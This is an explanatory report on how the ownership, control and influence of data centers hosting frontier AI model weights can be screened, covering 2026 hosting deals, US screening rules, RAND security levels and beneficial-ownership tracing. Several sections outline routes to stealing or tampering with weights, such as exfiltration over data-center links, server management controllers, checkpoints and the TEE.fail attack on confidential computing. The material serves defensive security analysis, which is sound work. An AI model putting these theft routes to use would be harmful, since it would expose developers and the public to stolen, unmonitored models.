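# Screening the ownership and control of data centers that host frontier AI model weights

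## Frontier model weights and the companies that host them

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the sale of shares to the public, describes model weights as internal numerical values that training adjusts until the model can recognize patterns in data. SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of Grok, in February 2026, and expects future versions of Grok to grow toward several trillion weights. At one or two bytes each, two trillion weights take up two to four terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive.

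The developers of the most capable models, usually called frontier models, often keep their model weights in data centers they do not own. The companies that own or run these data centers have shareholders, directors, lenders and suppliers, some of whom may be foreign. Governments have long screened such ties in defense contracting and foreign takeovers. How the same screening should apply to a company that holds another party's model weights is a newer and less settled question. A host is a company whose facility, machines or staff hold or run another party's weights. A compute operator, meaning a company that runs data centers or rents out AI chips, becomes a host once a developer places weights with it.

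### Why a copy is worth stealing, and why developers rent

A developer normally sells access to a model over a network, so customers send questions and receive answers without getting the weights. This lets the developer charge for use, look for misuse and close accounts. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without being charged, monitored or cut off, and can also train it further, for example to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Because a theft leaves the developer's own copy in place, the developer may not notice it.

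The copy also spares the thief the cost of making the model. *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter that follows AI companies' filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), puts the compute and infrastructure expense of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Much of that sum pays for serving customers, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale of a model's cost. The thief's gain is limited, because running a frontier model for many users takes many advanced chips and the developer's next model will make the stolen one look old. A copy is therefore worth most to a rival company or a state that already has chips and can use it at once.

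Despite that risk, developers place weights on other companies' machines because a chip must load a model's weights to run it, and no developer can build fast enough to own all the chips it wants. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares two figures from Anthropic's prospectus. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic's explanation is that customers want more computing than it can supply and that it has underestimated its needs in the past. Renting also shifts the borrowing to the landlord, who can use the developer's promise to pay rent to get a bank loan for the building.

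Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and spreads the work over several cloud companies. This protects Anthropic against the failure of any one supplier, but it also requires copies of the model weights in more places.

### The layers of a data center

Up to eight parties can be involved in an AI data center, though from the outside it appears to have one owner.

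| Layer | What it normally touches |
| --- | --- |
| Landowner | The ground and the ground lease; seldom enters the building |
| Building owner | The shell, the doors, and often the power and cooling plant |
| Facility operator | Guards, badges, power, cooling and cabling; its staff walk past the machines every day |
| Cloud provider | The software that assigns work to machines, the storage, and the administrators' accounts |
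| Owner of the chips | Legal title to the processors; handles them mainly at installation, repair or repossession |
| Tenant | The weights themselves and the programs that run them |
| Lender | Accounts, loan conditions and collateral; no machine unless the borrower defaults |
| Equipment supplier | Hardware before delivery; afterwards updates, spare parts and sometimes remote maintenance |

These layers don't correspond one-to-one with companies, so researchers have to decide which companies count as operators. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) counted companies that ran the data center or provided cloud services there, and left out those that only lent money or delivered hardware. They collected public information up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 data center projects outside the United States. They could not identify an operator for 53%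 of the projects, which made up 36% of the investment value. Some of those projects were still plans, and public reporting is thin in many countries, so the figure partly reflects the method. Still, operators have to be identified before they can be screened, and public information was not enough to do that for a large part of the sample.

### Three arrangements from 2026

In the simplest of the recent deals, Anthropic leased capacity at a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, for 20 years and about $19 billion. TeraWulf (2026), a listed data center developer, announced the lease in July. TeraWulf owns the land and buildings and will operate the facility. The company expects "an investment-grade credit" to support the lease, but it did not name the party behind that credit or say who will own the chips. The site is a former aluminum smelter on 790 acres with power lines already in place, according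 to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic inks $19B AI data center lease with TeraWulf* (2026), and new overhead lines can take years to build. No weights are there yet; TeraWulf plans to open the first part in the second half of 2027.

The land can also belong to someone other than the data center's developer. TeraWulf leased about 183 acres at a former coal plant in Lansing, New York, from Cayuga Operating Company under an 80-year ground lease (*TeraWulf secures 80-year lease for 400 MW data center expansion*, 2025), which will outlast any of the machines at the site.

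SpaceX runs two facilities, Colossus and Colossus II (the latter in Memphis, Tennessee), with about one gigawatt of computing power between them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026). Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that by October Anthropic had committed up to $120.5 billion to a company called SpaceX.AI LLC, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

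SpaceX is thus both the facility operator and the cloud provider, and Anthropic can hardly use the capacity without loading model weights onto it. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, since it trains Grok. Who owns the chips is less clear. Forlini (2026) writes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that SpaceX owns the Nvidia processors, but the news site SpaceWar describes a compute lease under which SpaceX pays about $20.2 billion to a firm run by Antonio Gracias, who sits on the SpaceX board. Both accounts can be true if SpaceX owns part of its hardware and rents the rest, in which case some of the chips in the same facility may belong to Gracias's firm.

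Anthropic's newest approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, instead separates the building from the chips. Outside partners find the land and power and manage the building, and Anthropic leases the chips. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first such facility opened in 2026, that Fluidstack USA I Inc. provides development and operations services, and that Anthropic leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom for five years at a time. A separate company, set up for the purpose, bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts that company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which relies on press reports, gives a slightly higher sum and says the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the loans.

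In an arrangement of this kind, it is hard to say which company is "the host". The operator's staff can reach the machines but do not own them, and the chips' legal owner may have no employees nearby. The lenders have no contact with the servers, but some hosts cannot open without their money. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading, the amended prospectus lists about $213.8 billion of commitments that either carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as the other party's ability to raise money.

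### Ownership, control and influence

Screening rules distinguish between ownership, control and influence, which everyday speech tends to mix up. Suppose an aunt put up the money for a bakery, holds the shares and collects the profit. She has ownership, even though she lives abroad and has never seen the kitchen. Her nephew has no shares, but he has control because the shop's rules let him hire the staff, set the recipes and decide who gets a key. A nearby hotel that buys most of the bread has influence. It cannot give the nephew orders, but he will probably bake a different loaf if it asks, because the bakery depends on its business.

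In large AI companies, the percentage of stock someone holds can be a poor measure of their control, even though shares usually carry votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company will receive a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to any profit. The holders of another class, mostly strategic business partners, have the same economic rights as ordinary shareholders but almost no vote. The founders' control is also limited, because an independent trust elects most of the board.

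Elon Musk controls SpaceX. According to the June prospectus, he was expected to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, with the power to elect the whole board. The eight directors include Gracias and Donald Harrison, a Google executive. Harrison's seat can matter because directors have influence over the company and insight into its business, and Google develops rival models, supplies Anthropic with computing and has invested in Anthropic.

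Influence is harder to measure because no register lists it. Cape Fear Advisors notes that one unnamed customer supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. The tenant therefore has some influence over its host. Hosts just as clearly have influence over their tenants. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. All three are also Anthropic's shareholders and customers.

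### The events that start a US screening

The United States has several tools for examining such ties, each triggered by a particular event. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) acts when a foreign investor buys into a US business or acquires certain property near sensitive sites. The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) apply when a company seeks classified government work. Export rules mainly apply when someone sends advanced chips or other controlled technology abroad.

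Two recent surveys by law firms list no duty that begins when an AI developer places weights with a host, which suggests that no such rule exists. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) finds no single US framework for data centers, only a collection of rules on investment, data, exports and supply chains. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (late October 2026) goes through a data center project stage by stage and advises its developers to check their investors, the site, the origin of the equipment and the customers.

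Some of the rules they do list come close to covering the companies that host model weights. A Justice Department program restricts access by certain countries, and persons tied to them, to bulk personal data and government-related data, including access through vendor and investment agreements. Model weights are ordinarily neither kind of data. The Commerce Department can intervene in technology supply chains that involve countries of concern. It once indicated that it was preparing rules specifically for data centers, but it had not published a draft as of June 2026. Bills in Congress would extend export control to remote use of advanced chips, but they too concern who uses the computing power and do little to address who looks after the weights.

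The surveys behind this negative result could miss a duty that falls only on model developers, because both firms write for people who build, finance and run data centers. A government customer may also require a similar check in its own contract. The surveys do support the conclusion that US law has no general check when weights are placed with a host, at least if the host is inside the country.

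The clearest example is the SpaceX deal, whose monthly price more than doubled between May and October 2026. An expansion of that kind requires no foreign purchase of shares, classified contract or shipment of chips abroad, so it triggers none of the three main tools. Ownership can also change after the weights have arrived. In the same July announcement as the Kentucky lease, TeraWulf said it had agreed to sell its 50.1% stake in a data center campus in Abernathy, Texas, to a group of investors led by Fluidstack. It did not name the others. If one of them is foreign, CFIUS may have a transaction to review, but the purchase would trigger that review regardless of what the machines on the campus hold.

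## What an owner or director could do with hosted weights

Owning shares in a host does not give an investor access to its machines. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, and managers decide who works in the building and who holds the administrator accounts. An owner who wanted a tenant's model weights would have to go through these people to get to someone with access to the machines. A majority shareholder can usually replace the whole board. A minority investor may get one seat, and a single director cannot give staff orders, though all directors normally see the same board papers.

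US reviewers are strict with deals that give a foreign investor control, governance rights, access to information or influence over operations, according to *Digital infrastructure* (2026), a survey of investment screening by the law firm Freshfields. Holding most of these powers does not harm the weights unless someone takes a further step.

| Power | To copy the weights | To alter them | To deny their use |
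| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointing managers and security staff | An appointee must get access to the machines and take a copy out unnoticed | An appointee must get permission to change files and evade the tenant's checks | An appointee must shut off power, cooling or the network |
| Setting the security budget | A thief must exploit the gaps that cuts leave | The same | Neglected equipment must fail, or an attacker must disable it |
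| Receiving technical information | Someone must use it to break in | The same | Someone must attack a weak point it reveals |
| Ordering access to a site | The visitor must get past locks, escorts and encryption | The visitor must tamper with hardware or storage | The visitor must damage or disconnect equipment |
| Cutting off service | No direct route | No direct route | No further step |
| Selling the company | The buyer must use one of the powers above | The same | The buyer must end or break the contract |

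Cutting off service is the only power that causes harm directly. The tenant loses computing capacity but keeps its other copies of the weights, so a developer that uses several hosts is harmed less.

The size of the weights makes them harder to copy. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, points out that nobody can memorize terabytes of weights or pass them on in conversation. But a ten-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data center, can transfer a two-terabyte file in less than half an hour. The tenant therefore depends on someone watching the connection, and that person may work for the host.

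An owner can reach the weights much more easily if the host runs the machines than if it owns only the building. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the baseboard management controller, a small processor in each server that works independently of the main operating system. Administrators can use it to restart the machine, change how it starts up and install low-level software. Facilities that train models also save checkpoints so that a long training run can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, according to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026).

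An intruder needs write access to the stored files to alter the weights. The tenant can detect a change by comparing the files' cryptographic hashes with those of a clean copy, provided the host cannot tamper with the machine that makes the comparison.

Control over the security budget and access to board papers are the powers least likely to raise suspicion. An owner can justify cutting guards as a way to save money, and a director has good reason to read an audit of the site's weaknesses. Either could use that power to make it easier for someone else to steal the weights, and investigators would struggle to prove intent. Suppliers and lenders can gain some of the same powers by contract, and foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) agreements are meant to remove several of them from foreign owners.

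### Orders from the owner's home state

A host's parent company may have no wish to harm a tenant but still receive an order from its own government, which can enforce the order because the parent's executives, bank accounts or property are within its reach. The parent can then comply by using its ordinary powers over the host, which include instructing managers, replacing those who refuse, and requesting a report that contains what the government wants. The host's staff may never learn where the request came from. The order gives the parent no new technical access, but it can override the parent's commercial interest in keeping tenants. A good business record is therefore weak evidence of how the parent will behave.

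China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the usual example of a legal duty to assist intelligence agencies. Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to assist national intelligence work in accordance with law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help, and Article 8 requires them to respect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organizations.

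Lawyers disagree about how far these duties go. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, relied on an opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun that the law gives the state no power to make a company plant back doors in its equipment and does not bind subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, answered that the wording matters little because a Chinese company has no realistic way to refuse the authorities. The argument about subsidiaries matters less than it seems for a host, because even if the law binds only the parent in China, the parent holds the votes that control the subsidiary.

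Europeans have a similar worry about American owners. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communications and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever that data is stored. Congress passed it while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Investigators normally need a judge's warrant to get the content of stored data. The US Justice Department says the Act did not extend US jurisdiction to any new companies and does not require providers to decrypt anything.

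European data protection authorities hold that a US order alone is not a sufficient legal basis for sending personal data out of the European Union, so a provider can face conflicting duties. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he said this had not happened so far. Lawyers disagree about when a US parent has "control" of data that its foreign subsidiary holds.

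The Act was not written with model weights in mind, but it would probably cover a cloud provider that stores a European developer's weights, because it applies to content that customers store. It probably would not cover a landlord that only rents out a building, since the landlord provides no computing service and has no control over the data. The Act serves criminal investigations, usually with a judge's approval, whereas the Chinese law serves intelligence work and requires no such approval.

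### The RAND security levels

Most discussions of how well a facility protects weights use a scale from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal weights, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What it requires of insiders, hosts and investors |
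| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relies on the normal protections of cloud data centers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Leaves insider threats out |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and hostile insiders | Gives no third-party service access to the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Demands vetting of investors and at least a separate room for the developer's machines |
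| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Lets nobody work with the system alone |

The security levels account for a hostile insider from SL3 upwards, but none of them accounts for a hostile host. They describe how a developer should secure its own organization, and are written as if the developer could trust the guards, logs and locks at a data center.

The requirements still apply to the host indirectly. From SL3 on, any supplier whose staff or services could access sensitive material must match the developer's own security. At SL4, the developer must also vet its investors to see whether they could apply improper pressure, and RAND suggests using the government's FOCI guidelines to help. Together, these rules imply that the host of an SL4 developer should vet its own investors too, although RAND does not draw that conclusion. RAND doubts that a cloud provider's standard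 service can meet SL4, but suggests that a more specialized service might.

As one SL4 measure, RAND proposes hardware that limits all data leaving the protected machines to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a two-terabyte model, that is about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly 3,000 characters of text per second. This limit would make secretly copying the weights very slow, but it would also leave far too little bandwidth for a large site to serve many customers. The experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and what they would cost.

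Under SL4, the security team also has a veto over decisions that could weaken protection. A host's board grants that veto and can revoke it, so a facility that reached SL4 before a takeover may not stay at that level afterward.

RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. In March 2026 a nonprofit group, the SL5 Task Force, published a first draft of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues). The draft standard puts the weights in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connection, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues warn that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. The draft builds on NIST's catalog of security controls, which already includes FOCI among the things to check in a supplier.

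By August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) had concluded that companies could already use proven technology to build SL5 facilities for running trained models. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to research know-how, some of which can leak in a brief conversation, so a director could take it without accessing any computers.

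Work on official standards is at an earlier stage. The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, and a government framework for AI data centers. FAI finds that developers and operators currently either treat AI facilities like traditional data centers or devise their own controls.

### Encryption in use and its limits

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to do its calculations, and whoever runs the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor set aside a protected area that the host's software cannot read. The hardware signs a statement of which code is running there, and the developer checks it before releasing the key that unlocks the weights. The host's administrators can still see how busy the machine is and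 switch it off.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement, though RAND judged the technology unready for production in 2024. It also said the protected area must withstand physical attack, keep its own key, and run only audited code that outputs nothing except the model's answers.

Commercial chips still fell short of this in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, so a weakness in that processor can expose the AI chip. They found no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

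That exclusion matters a great deal here because the host has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic, and recovered keys that the hardware uses to sign its statements. A host with such keys could convince a developer that a protected area exists when it does not. The researchers showed that the recovered keys also undermined the protection of Nvidia's AI chips.

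A physical attack on confidential computing takes skill and time alone with a server. A developer who uses confidential computing therefore has to trust only the people who can open the machines, rather than everyone with an administrator's password. An owner who appoints the guards and the maintenance crew has influence over those people.

### Whether a state needs shares at all

A good deal of evidence supports the objection that examining shareholders may be pointless because a capable state can steal weights by hacking or recruiting insiders. The two leaks of leading models that RAND cites, from Meta and the French developer Mistral, came through people who had been given the models to use, not through a purchase of shares. RAND also lists many cases in which states broke into well-defended organizations through software flaws, stolen passwords or recruited staff.

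Current defenses would not stop such a state either. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, on the blog attacksurfaceai, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users gained use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. This was less serious than stealing the model's weights, but the users needed no stake in any company to do it.

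An attacker who owns no part of a data center can also deny use of the weights it hosts. WilmerHale notes that drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

Ownership makes theft easier and helps conceal it. An outsider who tries to recruit an employee may be refused or reported, and a hacker has to find a way in and avoid detection. An owner can appoint a willing manager, read the security audits and send visitors who look like ordinary inspectors. The best evidence is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines for governments. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought it and, RAND notes, gained access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. Attackers without such a position may have to work much harder. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program, they set up several front companies to get one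 mechanic into the plant, according to press reports that RAND cites.

Crypto AG is an imperfect comparison, because its owners could weaken a product before customers received it, while a host would have to act against a tenant who may be watching. There is even less evidence about investors in AI. RAND warns that a state could make an innocent-looking investment and later use it to force access, but its example is an accusation that Huawei stole secrets through ordinary business dealings. RAND gives no case of an investor taking model weights through a stake in a host. States keep such operations secret, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

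Ownership also has drawbacks for a thief. An openly held stake puts the owner's name on record and gives the victim's government something to seize, so a state with good hackers may prefer hacking. Ownership is most useful when the state can hide behind other shareholders.

An ownership stake probably helps a thief more when the host's other defenses are strong. Where security is poor, hacking is easy and a thief gains little from owning shares. A host near SL4 or SL5 has closed most remote routes, so a thief needs help from the people who control the guards, choose the hardware and approve exceptions to the rules. Owners have a say in who those people are, so ownership checks are likely to matter most at the best-protected facilities.

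## Tracing beneficial owners through funds and holding companies

The direct shareholder of a data center operator is often another company, and that company's shareholder may be a fund. The beneficial owner is the person or state at the end of this chain. Investors use such chains for ordinary reasons, such as limiting their losses if a project fails or pooling money for a building that none of them could afford alone. A state can also use them to hide its interest in a host.

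### Drawing the ownership graph

An investigator begins with the company that runs the machines and lists each shareholder and the size of its stake. If a shareholder is a company or fund, the investigator lists its owners in the same way, and continues until every chain ends at a person, a government, or a listed company with only small shareholders. The result is an ownership graph, in which the points are companies, funds, people and governments, and the arrows are stakes.

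Some ownership chains stop early because a country keeps its company records closed. The investigator should keep the untraced part on the ownership graph as an unknown stake, since it may belong to someone who already appears elsewhere on the graph. For example, an investor with a known 15% stake could also hold an unknown 15%, for a total of 30%.

A single site may need several ownership graphs, because the facility operator, the cloud provider and the owner of the chips may have different shareholders. Each graph also needs a date, since investors can sell their stakes after the weights arrive.

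The next step is to add up each owner's stakes in the operator across all ownership chains. Investigators normally treat bodies of the same government, such as a sovereign wealth fund and a state bank, as a single owner.

An investor's total stake is harder to calculate when companies own shares in each other. Suppose an investor owns 40% of company A, A owns 50% of company B, and B owns 20% of A. The investor then also owns part of A through B. If *a* is the investor's total stake in A, then *a* = 0.40 + (0.20 × 0.50 × *a*), so *a* is about 44.4%.

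### Two ways to count a stake

The multiplication rule calculates an indirect stake by multiplying the ownership shares at each level. Someone who owns half of a company that owns half of an operator has a 25% stake in the operator. This stake is roughly the owner's share of the operator's profits, and a reviewer compares it with a threshold, often 25%.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers financial sanctions, uses the 50 percent rule. A company counts as restricted if restricted parties together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. Its stakes in other companies then count as restricted ownership too, so a company further down the chain can be restricted even when the original parties' indirect share of it is below half.

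The two rules can produce opposite results. Suppose two restricted state bodies hold 40% and 20% of a fund. The fund holds 55% of a holding company, which holds 60% of a data center operator.

| Company | Combined stake by multiplication | Result under the 50 percent rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund | 40% + 20% = 60% | Restricted, because the state bodies own more than half |
| Holding company | 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% | Restricted, because a restricted fund owns 55% |
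| Data center operator | 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.60 = 19.8% | Restricted, because a restricted company owns 60% |

Multiplying the ownership percentages at each level gives the two state bodies a combined 19.8% stake in the operator, below a 25% threshold, but the 50 percent rule still captures the operator. If the reviewer counted the two state bodies separately, their stakes would be only 13.2% and 6.6%.

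The results differ because a majority shareholder gets only part of a company's profits but can usually decide how the company uses all of its votes. The holding company's other investors are entitled to 45% of its profits, but they may have no say in whom it appoints to the operator's board. If a restricted party owns an operator through a chain of three stakes of exactly 50% each, the 50 percent rule covers the operator, even though multiplying the stakes gives the restricted party only 12.5%.

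Now suppose one restricted state body buys 49% of the operator directly, and no other restricted party owns a stake. Multiplication gives 49%, almost twice the threshold, but the 50 percent rule does not restrict the operator. If many small shareholders own the rest, the state body will win every ordinary vote unless holders of more than 96% of the other shares vote against it.

The fixed 50% threshold also makes the rule easy to avoid. In the original example, the smaller state body could cut its stake in the fund from 20% to 9% by selling the other 11%, possibly to a friendly buyer. The two bodies would then hold 49% of the fund, and neither the fund nor anything below it would count as restricted. Their stake in the operator, calculated by multiplying holdings along the ownership chain, would fall only from 19.8% to 16.2%.

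For a host, votes matter more than profits, because an owner needs votes to appoint managers or set the security budget. The 50 percent rule therefore captures the risk better, but it misses large minority stakes. A developer can apply both rules to the same graph and investigate further if either raises a concern. Neither rule is the legal test of control in US investment review, which also considers rights attached to small stakes.

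### Control that the percentages miss

Funds are the hardest case because the people who supply the money seldom run them. Most funds are partnerships in which investors, called limited partners, provide nearly all the capital. A general partner chooses the investments and votes the fund's shares, though it may have only 1% or 2% of the capital. If the two state bodies in the example are ordinary limited partners, they may have much less control over the operator than the 50 percent rule implies, while the general partner, which has the most control, barely counts in the ownership calculation.

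An investigator has to ask who owns the general partner and who can remove it. Large investors often negotiate side letters, private agreements that can give them extra information, a seat on an advisory committee or the right to invest directly alongside the fund.

When a company has more than one class of shares, screeners need to trace votes and profits in separate graphs. At Anthropic, for example, a graph showing only who receives the profits would leave out the founders' voting share.

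Convertible stock and loans can turn into ordinary shares later, so the usual precaution is to count them as if the holder had already converted them. An investor with 10 of a company's 100 shares, and a loan that converts into 50 new ones, owns 10% today but could own 60 of 150, or 40%, whenever the terms allow conversion.

A nominee holds shares or a directorship on someone else's behalf. Warning signs include a director with no background in the business or a shareholder who could not have afforded the shares. The best evidence is usually where the purchase money came from and where the dividends go. Corporate service firms also supply nominees for lawful reasons, so these signs justify more questions but do not prove concealment.

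Side agreements can matter as much as ownership stakes. Two investors with 30% each may promise to vote together, or a lender may get a veto over the budget. Public registers rarely include such contracts. US companies that seek classified work must declare many of these ties on Form SF 328, but a developer that rents computing power has no comparable right to this information. It can ask for the agreements before it signs, require the host to report changes, and place the weights elsewhere if the host refuses.

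### The affiliates rule

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the 50 percent rule to exports through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the affiliates rule. The bureau keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other parties that need a license to receive American goods and technology. Before the rule, a listed company's legally separate foreign subsidiary needed no such license unless the bureau had listed it by name. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until the bureau noticed.

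The affiliates rule covered any foreign company in which listed parties together owned at least 50%, directly or indirectly. In the bureau's example, listed company A owns 35% of company C, listed company B owns 15%, and C owns 50% of company D. Both C and D are restricted, although multiplying the stakes would give A and B only 25% of D. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied.

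The rule also required exporters to find out who owned their customers, and an exporter could be liable for a mistake made in good faith. If a customer had a listed owner but the exporter could not work out the size of the owner's stake, the exporter had to resolve the doubt, apply for a license or find an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security described a significant minority stake, or directors shared with a listed company, as a red flag that called for more checks. It also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50%.

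The affiliates rule was in force for only about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it from November 10, 2025 and set it to return automatically a year later. The bureau expected the suspension to spare exporters 245 license applications. That is few for such a broad rule, perhaps because many exporters would drop a doubtful customer rather than apply.

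The stay was due to end on November 9, 2026. Days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which keeps the rule out of force until January 10, 2027.

The bureau gave no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links it to trade talks with China. China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 US entities on the day the stay was due to end, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The timing makes the link likely. A developer should therefore not assume the affiliates rule will be in force throughout a long lease.

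Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little to help a developer choose a host in the United States, because it covered only foreign companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a newer rule on remote use of advanced chips. Whether it applies depends mainly on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, though it too requires checks on direct and indirect owners.

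### What company registers reveal

A beneficial ownership register records the people who ultimately own or control a company, as well as its immediate shareholders. The United States has one, but it now covers very few companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. The act exempted large operating companies and many investment funds from the start, so the register would have missed parts of many data centers' ownership chains anyway.

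In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners under the Corporate Transparency Act. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they need not name owners who are US persons. A foreign investor can therefore hold an American data center through a Delaware company that doesn't have to report anything to the Treasury's database. The public cannot search that database. The Act remains law, so the Treasury could restore the wider requirement with a new rule.

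Securities law provides some ownership information for hosts with listed shares. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed US company's voting shares generally has to disclose the holding publicly. But many operators, and most of the companies set up to own individual sites, are private.

The United Kingdom has the most open register of the three. Anyone can search it for free at Companies House, the national company registrar. It names people who hold more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint most of its board, or otherwise have significant influence or control. For years the registrar accepted filings with little checking. Identity checks became compulsory in November 2025 for new directors and people with significant control, with a one-year transition for existing ones. The checks confirm that a person exists but can't show whether that person is a nominee.

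The UK register covers an indirect stake only if the owner holds it through companies in which it has a majority or a similar degree of control. If the operator in the worked example were British and the two state bodies acted independently, neither would normally appear, because neither has a majority of the fund. If they agreed to vote together, each would count as holding 60% of the fund, and the chain of ownership would lead back to them. Some British companies may also name a UK parent instead of the final owner, so a searcher may have to go through several entries to find that owner.

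A separate UK register, open since 2022, covers foreign companies that own British land. It can help identify a data center's landlord, though some information about trusts is not public.

The European Union had public registers of beneficial owners until November 2022, when its Court of Justice struck down the requirement to open them to everyone. The judges held that general access interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data. Several countries closed their registers within days.

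A 2024 EU directive gives people with a legitimate interest in preventing money laundering access to member states' registers of beneficial owners. Journalists and campaign groups that work on the subject qualify, as do people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to put this into national law. A developer could try to use the provision for business partners to check a European host, but its main worry is theft by a state, which may not count as a legitimate interest.

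From July 2027, a new EU regulation will set a common ownership threshold of 25% or more and calculate indirect stakes by multiplying the holdings along the ownership chain. The 19.8% stake in the worked example would fall below that threshold, but the owners might still count as beneficial owners under the regulation's separate test for control.

### The disputed ownership of Megaspeed

Even a complete set of filings can leave it unclear who ultimately owns or controls a company, as with Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore. The allegations against it concern Nvidia chips that may have gone to China, not model weights, but a developer that wanted to rent its machines would have faced the same question about its ownership and control.

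Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its shares then passed to Huang Le Limited. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director until November 2023. That month, Swiftdata, a Singapore company only weeks old, became the sole shareholder.

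Swiftdata and Megaspeed have the same sole director and company secretary. For *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, the reporter Liang (2026) visited Swiftdata's registered address and found the design firm there. Its co-founder said the firm had been there for more than four years and he knew neither company. The design firm also has the same company secretary, which may explain why Swiftdata lists that address.

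A Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Megaspeed's links to rural Australian store raise fresh questions in Nvidia scandal* (2026), still calls Alice Huang a controlling shareholder. It also says US intelligence officials believed she was spying for Beijing, a claim China's government calls slander. Reuters did not explain how she held control, but she could have done so by owning Swiftdata directly or through a nominee. Singapore's authorities may know more, because companies there must report their controllers to a register that the public cannot search.

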